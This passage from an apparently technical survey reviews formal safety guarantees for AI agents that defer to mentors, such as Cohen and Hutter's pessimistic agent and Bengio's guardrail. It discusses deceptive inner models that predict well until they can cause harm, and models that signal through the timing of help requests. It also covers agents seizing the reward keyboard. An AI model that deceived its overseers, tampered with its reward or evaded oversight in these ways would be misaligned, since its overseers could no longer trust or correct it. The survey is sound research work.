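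KL limits have a similar drawback. An agent that never asks for help diverges from this base by at least log(1/(1 − θ)) nats per step, which adds up to about 10 nats over the same 1,000 steps. If the models agree on nothing, every action has infinite divergence and the agent can't act at all. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the agent ask for help when it doesn't act, and giving unfinished runs a utility of zero so that it has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

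### Whether the true model is on the list

All of this depends on realizability. Cohen argued in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that this assumption is easier to meet for imitation than for an agent that has to model the whole world, because an imitator only has to be bigger than the person it models, while an agent is always smaller than the world that contains it.

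Abram Demski disagreed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, posted three months later. Even if a person's behaviour were deterministic, a list that included an exact copy of the person's brain would be enormous. Demski's deliberately low estimate of its length was 10^100, the number of ways to configure 100 neurons with ten settings each. Without an exact copy, the best model on the list is only an approximation, and a worse one can overtake it by luck.

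Suppose a sound model of a trader predicts behaviour before public holidays poorly, a dangerous model predicts it well, and the two start with equal weights. If the dangerous model gives each of the trader's pre-holiday actions twice the probability that the sound model does, then 47 such actions in a row push the sound model out of the top set, even at α = 10^−14. The theorem guarantees that an exactly correct model is very unlikely to be pushed out this way, but it doesn't cover approximations. Cohen replied to Demski that a learner able to find these two models should also find one that combines their strengths. That is plausible for two simple facts about a trader, but it isn't a proof. The 2022 paper acknowledges that no computer model will match a real demonstrator exactly, and expresses the hope that the imitator will be safe if the best approximation is.

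Designers also have to choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w but have no general method for estimating w. If w is ten times smaller than designers thought and they lower α to match, the limit on the summed cubes grows about 10,000 times. Having the demonstrator make every choice for an initial period can help, because designers can treat the posterior at the end as a new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently mispredict each action, the true model's weight doubles at every step and can rise a million-fold in 20 steps, but it hardly rises if the wrong models each err at a different time.

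A commenter on Cohen's post gave an example of what happens when α is too large. One of 10 billion equally likely models is correct. The others predict the demonstrator perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, then all predict an action that kills the demonstrator. With α = 0.0001, the top set holds 10,000 models that have so far been equally accurate. The correct model probably isn't among them, in which case the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking for help.

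Later questions get no answer, and the imitator treats the silence as the demonstrator's choice. It discards every model that predicted anything else and, in the commenter's reading, concludes that the demonstrator had meant to be killed all along. With α = 10^−11, all the models are in the top set, the correct one disagrees, and the imitator asks for help. Both outcomes agree with the theorem, since the limit α/w is a million in the first case, which is vacuous, and 10 per cent in the second.

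### How many questions a cautious imitator needs

The title of Cohen's post refers to the problem that training may select a model with its own goal, which predicts well only until predicting badly would better serve that goal. Much of the discussion was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask to guard against such models.

One commenter described a case where an imitator can't avoid asking often. There are 1,000 equally likely models, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all 999 wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, every model predicts the correct action except one. The imitator sees one model disagreeing with the rest on every decision, so it has to ask each time.

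In cases like this, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. An ordinary Bayesian learner's total error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which is about 14 when w is one in a million. The commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a human demonstrator, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models of a person would mispredict something almost immediately, so each early question would eliminate a large share of them. The number of later questions would depend on how much weight deliberately misleading models have compared with the correct one. The commenter was less reassured, because if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct one were 100 bits longer than a misleading one, and that difference alone could mean 2^100 questions.

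Cohen guessed that a misleading model would instead be longer than the correct one, because it has to contain everything needed to predict the demonstrator, plus a rule for when to stop. The commenter answered that a short program might compute the demonstrator's behaviour indirectly, without containing the correct model in its original form. The copies that change their predictions only after a new event are all longer than their originals, which fits Cohen's view, but nobody in the exchange showed that every misleading model has to be built that way.

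Another reply sketched an algorithm that needs fewer questions. It assumes a deterministic demonstrator who chooses between two actions, a known lower limit δ on the correct model's prior, and a known upper limit ε on the combined prior of all misleading models. The imitator takes an action if the combined prior of the surviving models that predict it exceeds that of the models that predict the other by more than ε, since misleading models alone can't account for such a margin. The imitator also acts if all surviving models agree, and otherwise it asks.

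At first each question eliminates about half of the surviving weight, and later each one eliminates at least one model. The number of questions is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to about 110 questions, whereas 1/δ is 100,000. A commenter expected ε/δ to be squared for demonstrators who act partly at random, which would raise the figure to about 10,000. Neither version is practical if ε/δ is near 2^100. The sketch also assumes that following sound models is always safe, but a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a different harmless model recommended each one.

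### When the imitator asks

Demski's strongest objection was that a misleading model in the top set can control when the imitator asks for help, because it can trigger a request just by disagreeing. A self-driving car might hand over to a person in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. More generally, any request for help affects the world somehow, and a request at a well-chosen moment might do great harm.

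Cohen replied that asking for help changes little in the driving case. If a person who suddenly has to take the wheel would crash, accurate models predict the crash, and the imitator crashes without asking. This answers the objection about timing. Another problem is that the imitator is copying someone who wasn't ready. Cohen suggested alerting the person a few seconds early and letting them drive in a simulator before their choices count, though some of the alerts would be false alarms.

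A model could try to send signals through the timing of questions, but one that makes a clearly wrong prediction drops out after one question. The timing of one question within a million steps conveys at most about 20 bits, which Cohen thought too little to cause a catastrophe. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel. Cohen's limit is also less firm when demonstrators act partly at random, because a model that gives an action a probability of 0.69 when the true figure is 0.7 slightly raises the chance of a question and loses very little weight.

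The theorems on KL divergence and rare events rule out these effects by assuming a "fair" setting. The environment has to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it, and the demonstrator's choices can't depend on who chose the earlier actions. A market isn't fair if prices move while the imitator waits for an answer, or if a trader becomes careless because the imitator usually does the work. The limits on losing the true model and on asking for help don't need this assumption.

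Another comment on the post pointed out that a model might do harm through the physical side effects of running it, such as interference with the hardware. The imitator's rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the models' outputs. The commenter knew of no better defence than homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

### Approximating the imitator

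The theorems require the imitator to compare every model on its list. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that how to approximate this tractably was an open question, and that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained in a way that reflected the idea. They thought a collection of separately trained networks might be progress, but were reluctant to endorse using such a collection where catastrophe is possible, unless designers had a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities.

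A collection helps only if at least one network is right when the others are wrong. If one training run in ten produced a trustworthy network and the runs were independent, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of including one. If only one run in 10,000 did, the same chance would require about 23,000 runs. Demski expected the runs to almost always succeed or fail together, because networks trained by the same method are likely to share that method's faults. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* raised the same worry, and Cohen agreed, claiming a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

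The commenter who had coined the term "inner alignment" at first dismissed the work, thinking Cohen had assumed that the trained model itself was a perfect Bayesian. After learning that Bayesian updating represented the training process, the commenter withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic, but still thought most of the danger came from how gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent improves a single network step by step and doesn't keep alternative models whose disagreement could prompt a request for help.

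Simple versions of the idea have worked in experiments. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Menda and colleagues, which made an imitator more robust by having it hand control to the demonstrator when several trained models disagreed. Those experiments used environments that restart, so they didn't test the imitator where a mistake can be permanent. Consensus sampling, covered later, is a related method for combining a small number of models.

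The forum discussion also produced a proposal to train a single network to be cautious. It would practise on a large number of artificial worlds in which the true probabilities are known. It would score zero for asking, and for a prediction it would score approximately

1 − (1 − δ) × (largest ratio of a predicted probability to the true one)

δ is a small number that designers choose. With δ = 0.1, a perfect prediction scores 0.1, and one that doubles the probability of any outcome scores −0.8. A prediction scores better than asking for help only if it overestimates no outcome's probability by more than about 11 per cent, which is close to the one-sided condition that a quantilizer's base has to meet. Another participant objected that a high score in training doesn't show what the network will do later, because a network with access to real text could work out that training was over. In reply,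 the proposer suggested drawing the artificial worlds from a distribution broad enough to include the real one, which again assumes realizability.

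## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

An imitator that asks for help can at best match its demonstrator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that may do better, because it plans with its own models of the world and defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward. The agent plans for the worst world it still considers plausible. The paper's safety theorem limits the chance that the agent causes something that has never happened before, and the theorem doesn't require a base distribution.

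### How the agent chooses and when it defers

The agent has a list of world-models, which predict the next observation and reward from the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. It also has a list of models of the mentor. It gives every model a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average future reward, with later rewards counting for less. At each step the agent does the following:

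1. Keep the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. Find each policy's worst-case value, which is its lowest value in any of the kept models.
3. Pick the policy with the highest worst-case value.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and work out the value the mentor would achieve if both were correct.
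5. Defer to the mentor if that value beats the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise, take the chosen policy's next action.

Suppose a trading agent has four world-models and is comparing two policies.

| World-model | Posterior probability | Value of aggressive trading | Value of cautious trading |
|---|---|---|---|
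| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |

Aggressive trading has the higher average value, 0.81 against 0.57 for cautious trading. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only A and B and trades aggressively. With β = 0.95, it also keeps C, in which aggressive trading crashes the market and earns nothing, so it prefers cautious trading, with a worst-case value of 0.5. If the mentor's value is 0.7 under the models it draws, and the random margin is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 10 per cent of the time. With β = 0.99, it also keeps D, so its worst-case value falls to 0.1 and it defers 30 per cent of the time.

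### Why causing something new looks worthless

Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a market crash. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. The proof compares the true world with a copy that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

Write w for the prior probability of the true world, and c for the altered world's prior divided by w. If every extra bit of program halves the prior, and it takes 20 bits to recognize E and switch off the reward, then c is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The proof has four steps:

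1. Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so Bayesian updating never changes the ratio between them. The altered world's posterior probability stays at c times the true world's.
2. The true world's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far. By the same argument that kept the true model in the imitator's top set, it has a chance of at most 1/k of ever falling to w/k. It therefore stays above (1 − β)/c with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw).
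3. While it does, the altered world has a posterior probability above 1 − β. The agent can't cover a share β of its belief without the altered world, so it keeps that world in its set.
4. If a policy's next action causes E, the policy earns nothing in the altered world, so its worst-case value is zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it defers.

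Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

Either the mentor chooses the action that first causes E, or E never happens. The altered world resembles the copies that switch after a new event. A KL-limited agent could exploit those copies, but here the same kind of switch makes the agent careful.

If w is one in a million and c is 2^(−20), designers need 1 − β to be about 10^(−14) to keep the chance of failure to 1 per cent. The table shows how the required value changes with w and the length of the extra program.

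| Extra bits | c | 1 − β if w is one in a million | 1 − β if w is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^(−6) | 10^(−14) | 5 × 10^(−9) |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 8 × 10^(−39) | 4 × 10^(−33) |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^(−302) | 9 × 10^(−310) | 5 × 10^(−304) |

Cohen and Hutter argue that a small w is not a serious obstacle, because an initial period led by the mentor can raise it, as with the imitator. The increase might be from one in a million to one half. Such a period does not improve c, because no amount of experience without E can distinguish the two worlds. A program that recognizes a market crash from raw observations would surely need more than 20 bits.

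One choice of β covers many events at once. The guarantee can fail only if the true world's posterior probability falls too low. Otherwise, the agent avoids being the first to cause any event whose c is at least 2^(−20). Designers therefore don't have to add up a separate 1 per cent risk for each possible harm.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent's list must include both the true world and its altered copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model computable within some limit on time and memory. Checking for E must also fit within that limit. If the limit is polynomial time, the theorem covers any event that a program can recognize in polynomial time, even if no one has written the program.

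The proof of the safety bound uses no facts about the mentor-models, so the bound holds even if the agent's model of its mentor is badly wrong, though the agent may then defer too often or too rarely. By contrast, an error in the learned base can weaken the quantilizer's bound by a factor of 1/q. However, the pessimistic agent has to learn a model of the world, which is harder than modeling the demonstrator.

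The guarantee also applies only to the action that completes E. Suppose the agent builds up a position so large that a crash must follow at the next step whatever anyone does. At that step, every action has a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers, but the mentor can no longer prevent the crash. The theorem does cover the earlier event "a crash has become unavoidable", which is also unprecedented, but the c for that event is probably smaller because a program needs a model of the market to recognize it.

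One corollary is that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. A program that recognizes this event may have to contain a description of the mentor. If that description takes 10,000 bits, 1 − β has to be around 10^(−3,000). The corollary also doesn't cover an action that the mentor would take one time in a billion.

### Performance

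Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. These results require the mentor's true policy to be on the list of mentor-models, and every reward in the true world to exceed some positive minimum, so that the agent eventually stops considering worlds with zero reward.

The proof relies on the agent's remaining world-models coming to agree with the true world about the consequences of what the agent actually does. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring with at least some minimum probability. It would then observe the results of the mentor's actions, raise its worst-case estimate of their value to the true value, and take those actions itself.

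Neither result establishes how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because these can contain traps, which an agent can enter but not leave.

They argue informally that the agent would often outperform a person. To estimate by how much at β = 0.99, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns in their surroundings that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and they tentatively answer "very often". But at β = 0.99, the safety bound is vacuous unless cw exceeds 0.01, so even with w = 0.5 it covers only events that add five bits or fewer. At 1 − β = 10^(−14), an agent could safely rely only on patterns it is almost certain are real, and people probably miss far fewer of these.

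Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose that operators type the reward into a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another, it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives this plan no more value than it has in the second, where seizing the keyboard presumably displeases the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and don't claim to have proved it.

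### No limit on how often

Ratio caps limit how much more likely the agent can make a harm, but the pessimistic agent's theorem covers only the harm's first occurrence. If the traders' record already contains one crash, a quantilizer's cap limits the next crash just as it limited the first. For the pessimistic agent, "a crash" is no longer unprecedented. "A second crash" and "a crash after the agent took over" are still unprecedented, but each description needs extra bits, and the agent has already seen that the world can go on giving rewards after a crash.

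Cohen and Hutter wondered whether their agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, and found a counterexample. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. In the limit, the agent must do at least as well from every point onwards. Strict alternation would not be enough, because whenever tails came first, the discounted value would be below 0.75 (0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9). The agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

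Suppose an observer watches the choices and at first thinks they are equally likely to come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one. If the mentor makes every choice, the observer has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased. If the agent chooses instead, the observer is sure to become that certain eventually, provided the suspected bias is small enough. The ratio of these two probabilities grows without limit as the observer demands more certainty, so there is no fixed cap on how many times more likely an event can be under the agent than under its mentor.

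The observer's conclusion is an unprecedented event, so the safety theorem applies to it. Both results can hold only because, if β is close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer. The agent chooses heads too often until one more would convince the observer, then leaves that choice to the mentor, whose coin eventually lands on heads. The outcome here is harmless, but the example shows that an agent can satisfy the theorem and still bring its mentor to a point where an ordinary action causes an unprecedented event.

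### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity between situations instead of a list of possible worlds. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities across the T steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

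The main assumption is *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the risk at that step differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Plaut and colleagues proved that this assumption alone isn't enough. As an example, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be divided into 10,000 equal sections, with the safe one of two actions chosen independently at random in each. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, averaging 1 in 40,000 when L is 1. An agent that faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In general, if the agent asks about a vanishing share of situations, its worst-case regret tends to 1.

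The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm. For the richer classes it covers, it further assumes that situations are not too concentrated, which amounts to a ratio cap relative to a uniform distribution. The agent keeps weights on candidate policies and updates them by occasionally asking the mentor questions at random. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation. The mistakes it makes without asking are then rare, and each adds only a little risk.

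Plaut and colleagues proved that, over T planned steps in situations with n features, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, so the total added risk of catastrophe tends to zero as T grows. The agent asks the mentor on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T questions, a share of the steps that also tends to zero. Both the risk bound and the share of questions shrink slowly when n is large. If the constant factors equal 1, the bound on added risk after a million steps is about 14 per cent with one feature. With ten features, the bound stays above 100 per cent, and so is uninformative, until about 10^42 steps.

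Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the method to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it misses afterwards counts against it. They proved that the lost reward is at most about T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. The factor of T + 1 arises because a small chance of straying into worse states can affect every later step.

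The result limits lost reward to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T and the number of questions to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If all other factors equal 1, the agent could ask questions on 3 per cent of its first million steps when n = 1, 53 per cent when n = 10 and 93 per cent when n = 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial record of demonstrations could improve them considerably. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

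These theorems treat learned distributions differently from the one-sided condition on a quantilizer's base. The agent's model of the mentor can be wrong, but only in familiar situations, where local generalization limits the damage. The assumption of local generalization fails in a market where a tiny difference in price triggers a wave of forced sales, unless the description of the situation includes whatever triggers the sales.

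### Delegation in a finite world

Kosoy's 2019 delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger performance guarantee under narrower assumptions. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, which makes Bayesian updating feasible. It also assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Under these assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, not just the mentor's, as the discount factor approaches 1.

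A safe but mediocre trader could thus help an agent become an excellent one. The mentor shows which actions are safe, and the agent works out which of them are best. But the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The agent can also eventually ask about every state in a finite world, but not in a real market, which never returns to exactly the same state.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

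*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor available. The agent chooses between following an existing policy and abstaining, which always earns zero. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It does well in one known, typical situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

Their agent abstains in every situation farther than ln T from the typical one. Within that radius it divides the space into small cells, tries the policy in each, and stops using it in a cell once it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative. With T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 14, so a single experiment can lose about 14 times the largest possible gain, a loss the agent accepts in order to learn.

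For independent situations drawn from any fixed distribution, the average regret per step tends to zero. Some caution is necessary, because an agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance from the typical situation is infinite. But caution can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If every situation is very far from the typical one, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. Liaw and Plaut's agent never asks for help, but it depends on doing nothing being safe, as it usually is for a trader who declines an order but not for a driver who stops steering on a motorway.

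### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a guardrail that is separate from the agent. Any agent can propose an action, and the guardrail blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold rival theories that fit the data. Averaging the members' risk estimates is unsafe if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. But as long as one member has the correct theory, if no member puts an action's risk above 1 per cent, the true risk is at most 1 per cent.

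The guardrail uses the same kind of top set as the imitator that asks for help, applied to theories of the world. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory and δ an acceptable chance of failure. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set

If w is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, α has to be below 10^(−8). A theory with a posterior probability of 10^(−6) that predicts certain disaster is then in the top set and can block the action on its own. A theory with a posterior probability of 10^(−9) usually has no influence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and all the theories differ, then with enough data the guardrail can instead use only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted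 harm. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data is enough.

Unlike the pessimistic agent's theorem, this one covers repeated harms, because it limits the probability of harm from each action whether or not the harm has happened before. But designers have to supply data that carry information about harm, and the limit applies to each action separately. With a threshold of 10 per cent per action, an agent that always acts at the threshold does harm at least once in 93 per cent of runs of 25 actions.

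Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns their average rewards as it plays. Any single reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, one of them true. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The theorem is informative in this game only if α is below 1/1,024, so it gave no useful guarantee at those intermediate values.

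The table sets the six guarantees side by side, leaving out logarithms and constant factors.

| Work | Main assumptions | What the theorem limits | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | True world and its altered copies on the list | Chance that the agent causes an unprecedented event | Probability tends to zero, at no stated rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, on catastrophe | Local generalization; mentor's policy in a known, learnable class | Risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's: T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times |
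| Plaut and colleagues, on reward | The same, with local generalization for the world's transitions | Reward lost relative to the mentor: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses; a mentor who is always safe and sometimes optimal | Average reward lost relative to the best policy | Can eventually ask about every state |
| Liaw and Plaut | Independent situations; smooth reward; abstaining is safe | Reward lost: T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus gains missed in distant situations | Never |
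| Bengio and colleagues | True theory on the list; data about harm | Probability of harm from each action | Never; it blocks the action |

### Computation and missing models

Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an ideal and offer no tractable version for complex worlds. Their algorithm, which approximates the agent to any chosen precision, goes through every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even a world with only two actions, two observations and two rewards has more than 10^414 such histories. The guardrail avoids long-range planning but still has to search for the most alarming plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do this search, and warn that an agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors.

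Realizability is a more basic difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about it apply here because the true world contains the agent, its mentor and everyone they trade with. A practical system would probably replace the list with a few trained networks, but the proof depends on an altered copy of the true world for every possible E. There is no particular reason to expect networks trained on the same record to predict disaster after an event that isn't in it.

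Plaut and colleagues' agent does not model the world, but it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's exact policy. This assumes realizability for the mentor rather than for the world. The mentor must also always respond to the same situation in the same way.

### When the mentor errs

Every guarantee that relies on a mentor is weaker if the mentor makes mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not cover the mentor's own actions. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous error each time the agent defers, the total risk over 1,000 deferrals is about 10 per cent. The risk per deferral may also be higher than the mentor's past error rate, because the agent chooses when to defer and has influenced the situations the mentor faces.

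The mentor of a pessimistic agent has an easier job than a supervisor in one respect, because the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor watching an agent may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never stumble into it alone.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's risk of causing a catastrophe is at most the mentor's risk plus the regret. If the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole task, the agent's chance is at most 5 per cent plus the regret. They suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

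### Everything is new under some description

The first trade in a newly listed share and the first trade on a leap day are both unprecedented events. For each such event, the agent's list contains a world in which all reward stops as soon as it happens. The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as crashes, so an agent with 1 − β = 10^(−14) probably avoids being the first to cause either.

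Some novelties are unavoidable. When the step counter reaches a million, every action is the first action at step one million. If the agent still considers a world in which reward ends at that step, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers. The mentor acts, a reward arrives, and the agent permanently discards that world. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions, so in the worst case the mentor might have to demonstrate roughly a million harmless novelties. The number could be much smaller, because one action can be new in many ways at once, but the theorem that deferral dies out doesn't bound it.

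Bengio and colleagues list the same difficulty first among their open problems. However much data an agent has, simple theories that fit it may still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much this would hamper the agent, but they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

That remedy covers only what the mentor is willing to try. If the traders never buy a newly listed share, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. The agent can outperform its mentor, but only through behaviour that the theorem does not restrict. It can do familiar things more often, as with heads in the coin example, or do new things whose descriptions are too long for the theorem to cover.

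## Bounds computed from calibration data or from several models

Developers can compute two newer kinds of guarantee for models they already have, whereas no real computer can run the pessimistic agent in a complex world. Both use a model's sampled outputs and the probabilities it gives them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set a ratio cap by testing the outputs of a policy that already does little harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, draw answers from several models and keep those that enough of the models agree on.

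### Setting a ratio cap from tested outputs

Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy, whose average loss is at most some tolerance r, and an optimized policy that somebody has trained to score well. A loss here is a harm that designers can measure, between 0 and some maximum M, so it is not a hidden cost. Write S(a) for the safe policy's probability of action a and O(a) for the optimized policy's. For any clipping level β, designers can form a policy between the two:

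P(a) = min(O(a), β × S(a))/ψ

The number ψ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is very small, clipping affects every action and P is the same as the safe policy. If β is very large, P is the same as the optimized policy. No action is more than β/ψ times as likely under P as under the safe policy, so β/ψ is a ratio cap.

Designers could estimate the average loss for each β and use the largest β that looks safe. But that choice favours policies whose estimates happen to be too low. Prinster and colleagues instead use a conformal method, which compares a new case with past ones and assumes no model of how losses arise:

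1. Draw n actions from the safe policy and record the loss from each.
2. Starting with a very small β, give each record a weight of P(a)/S(a).
3. Add an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and a loss of M, and work out the weighted average loss.
4. Raise β until this adjusted loss first exceeds r, then use the last value that passed.

The imaginary record stands for the agent's next action, whose loss is still unknown. The search starts at the cautious end because average loss can rise and fall as β grows, and a search from the other end might stop at a value that passed only by luck. To act, the agent draws an action from the optimized policy, keeps it with probability min(1, β × S(a)/O(a)), and otherwise draws again.

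Suppose a trading firm has a cautious model that places large orders 5 per cent of the time and small orders otherwise. A newer model, trained for profit, places large orders 80 per cent of the time. The firm counts a loss of 1 when an order breaches its risk limits, and tolerates breaches on up to 5 per cent of orders. It tests 1,000 of the cautious model's orders. Of the 50 large ones, 5 breached the limits, and none of the small ones did.

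| β | Ratio cap β/ψ | Share of large orders | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 2.8 | 8.2 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 43% | 5.1% |
| 16 (no clipping) | 16 | 80% | 9.4% |

The search stops just below β = 2.9, where 42 per cent of the firm's orders are large. If a tenth of large orders breach the limits, the true breach rate is 4.2 per cent. The agent needs about three draws from the newer model for each order.

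If all five breaches had come from small orders, the adjusted loss would never have exceeded 1.7 per cent, and the firm could have used the newer model unchanged. A bound based only on the cautious model's average loss of 0.5 per cent and a ratio cap of 16 would have allowed breaches on 8 per cent of orders. The test record can justify a looser cap because it shows where the losses occur.

### The guarantee and its conditions

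Let ε be the average relative change in β when designers leave one record out of the calculation instead of another. Prinster and colleagues proved that

expected loss ≤ r + max(r, M − r) × ε

This holds for a record of any size. It assumes that the safe policy's true average loss is at most r, that both policies give positive probability to the same actions, that at least one β passes the test, and that new situations come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The theorem needs no assumption about how smoothly losses vary, because changing β by 10 per cent changes an action's probability by at most 10 per cent.

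The extra term can matter. In the example, removing one breach from the record would raise β from 2.9 to about 4.1, an increase of 41 per cent, and the next order is a breach about 5 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, the extra term is about 0.02, which raises the firm's guaranteed limit from 5 per cent to 7 per cent. Prinster and colleagues constructed a case in which a companion method, with no limit on this kind of instability, has an expected loss 1.5 times the target.

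For a record from a single safe policy, the weights are the ratios in step 2. After several rounds of retraining, the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived. The experiments approximated these weights and estimated the largest weight from a sample. The theorem covers neither shortcut, but designers can avoid estimating the largest weight by using β/ψ, which no weight can exceed.

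The guarantee also holds only on average over possible test records and situations. A firm with an unusually lucky record may choose too large a β, and the loss in one kind of situation may be well above r if it is lower in others.

Designers need very long records to bound the harm from rare disasters. If a record contains no losses, the adjusted loss comes entirely from the imaginary record and is about (ratio cap × M)/n. To allow a cap of 100 in the running example, with a largest cost of 1,000 and a tolerance of 1, designers need about 100,000 harmless actions. The 3/n limit requires 300,000 because it holds with 95 per cent confidence, whereas this method guarantees only an average. A single crash in the record of 100,000 would halve the cap to about 50. With only 10,000 harmless actions, the cap could be no higher than about 10.

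### Experiments with conformal control

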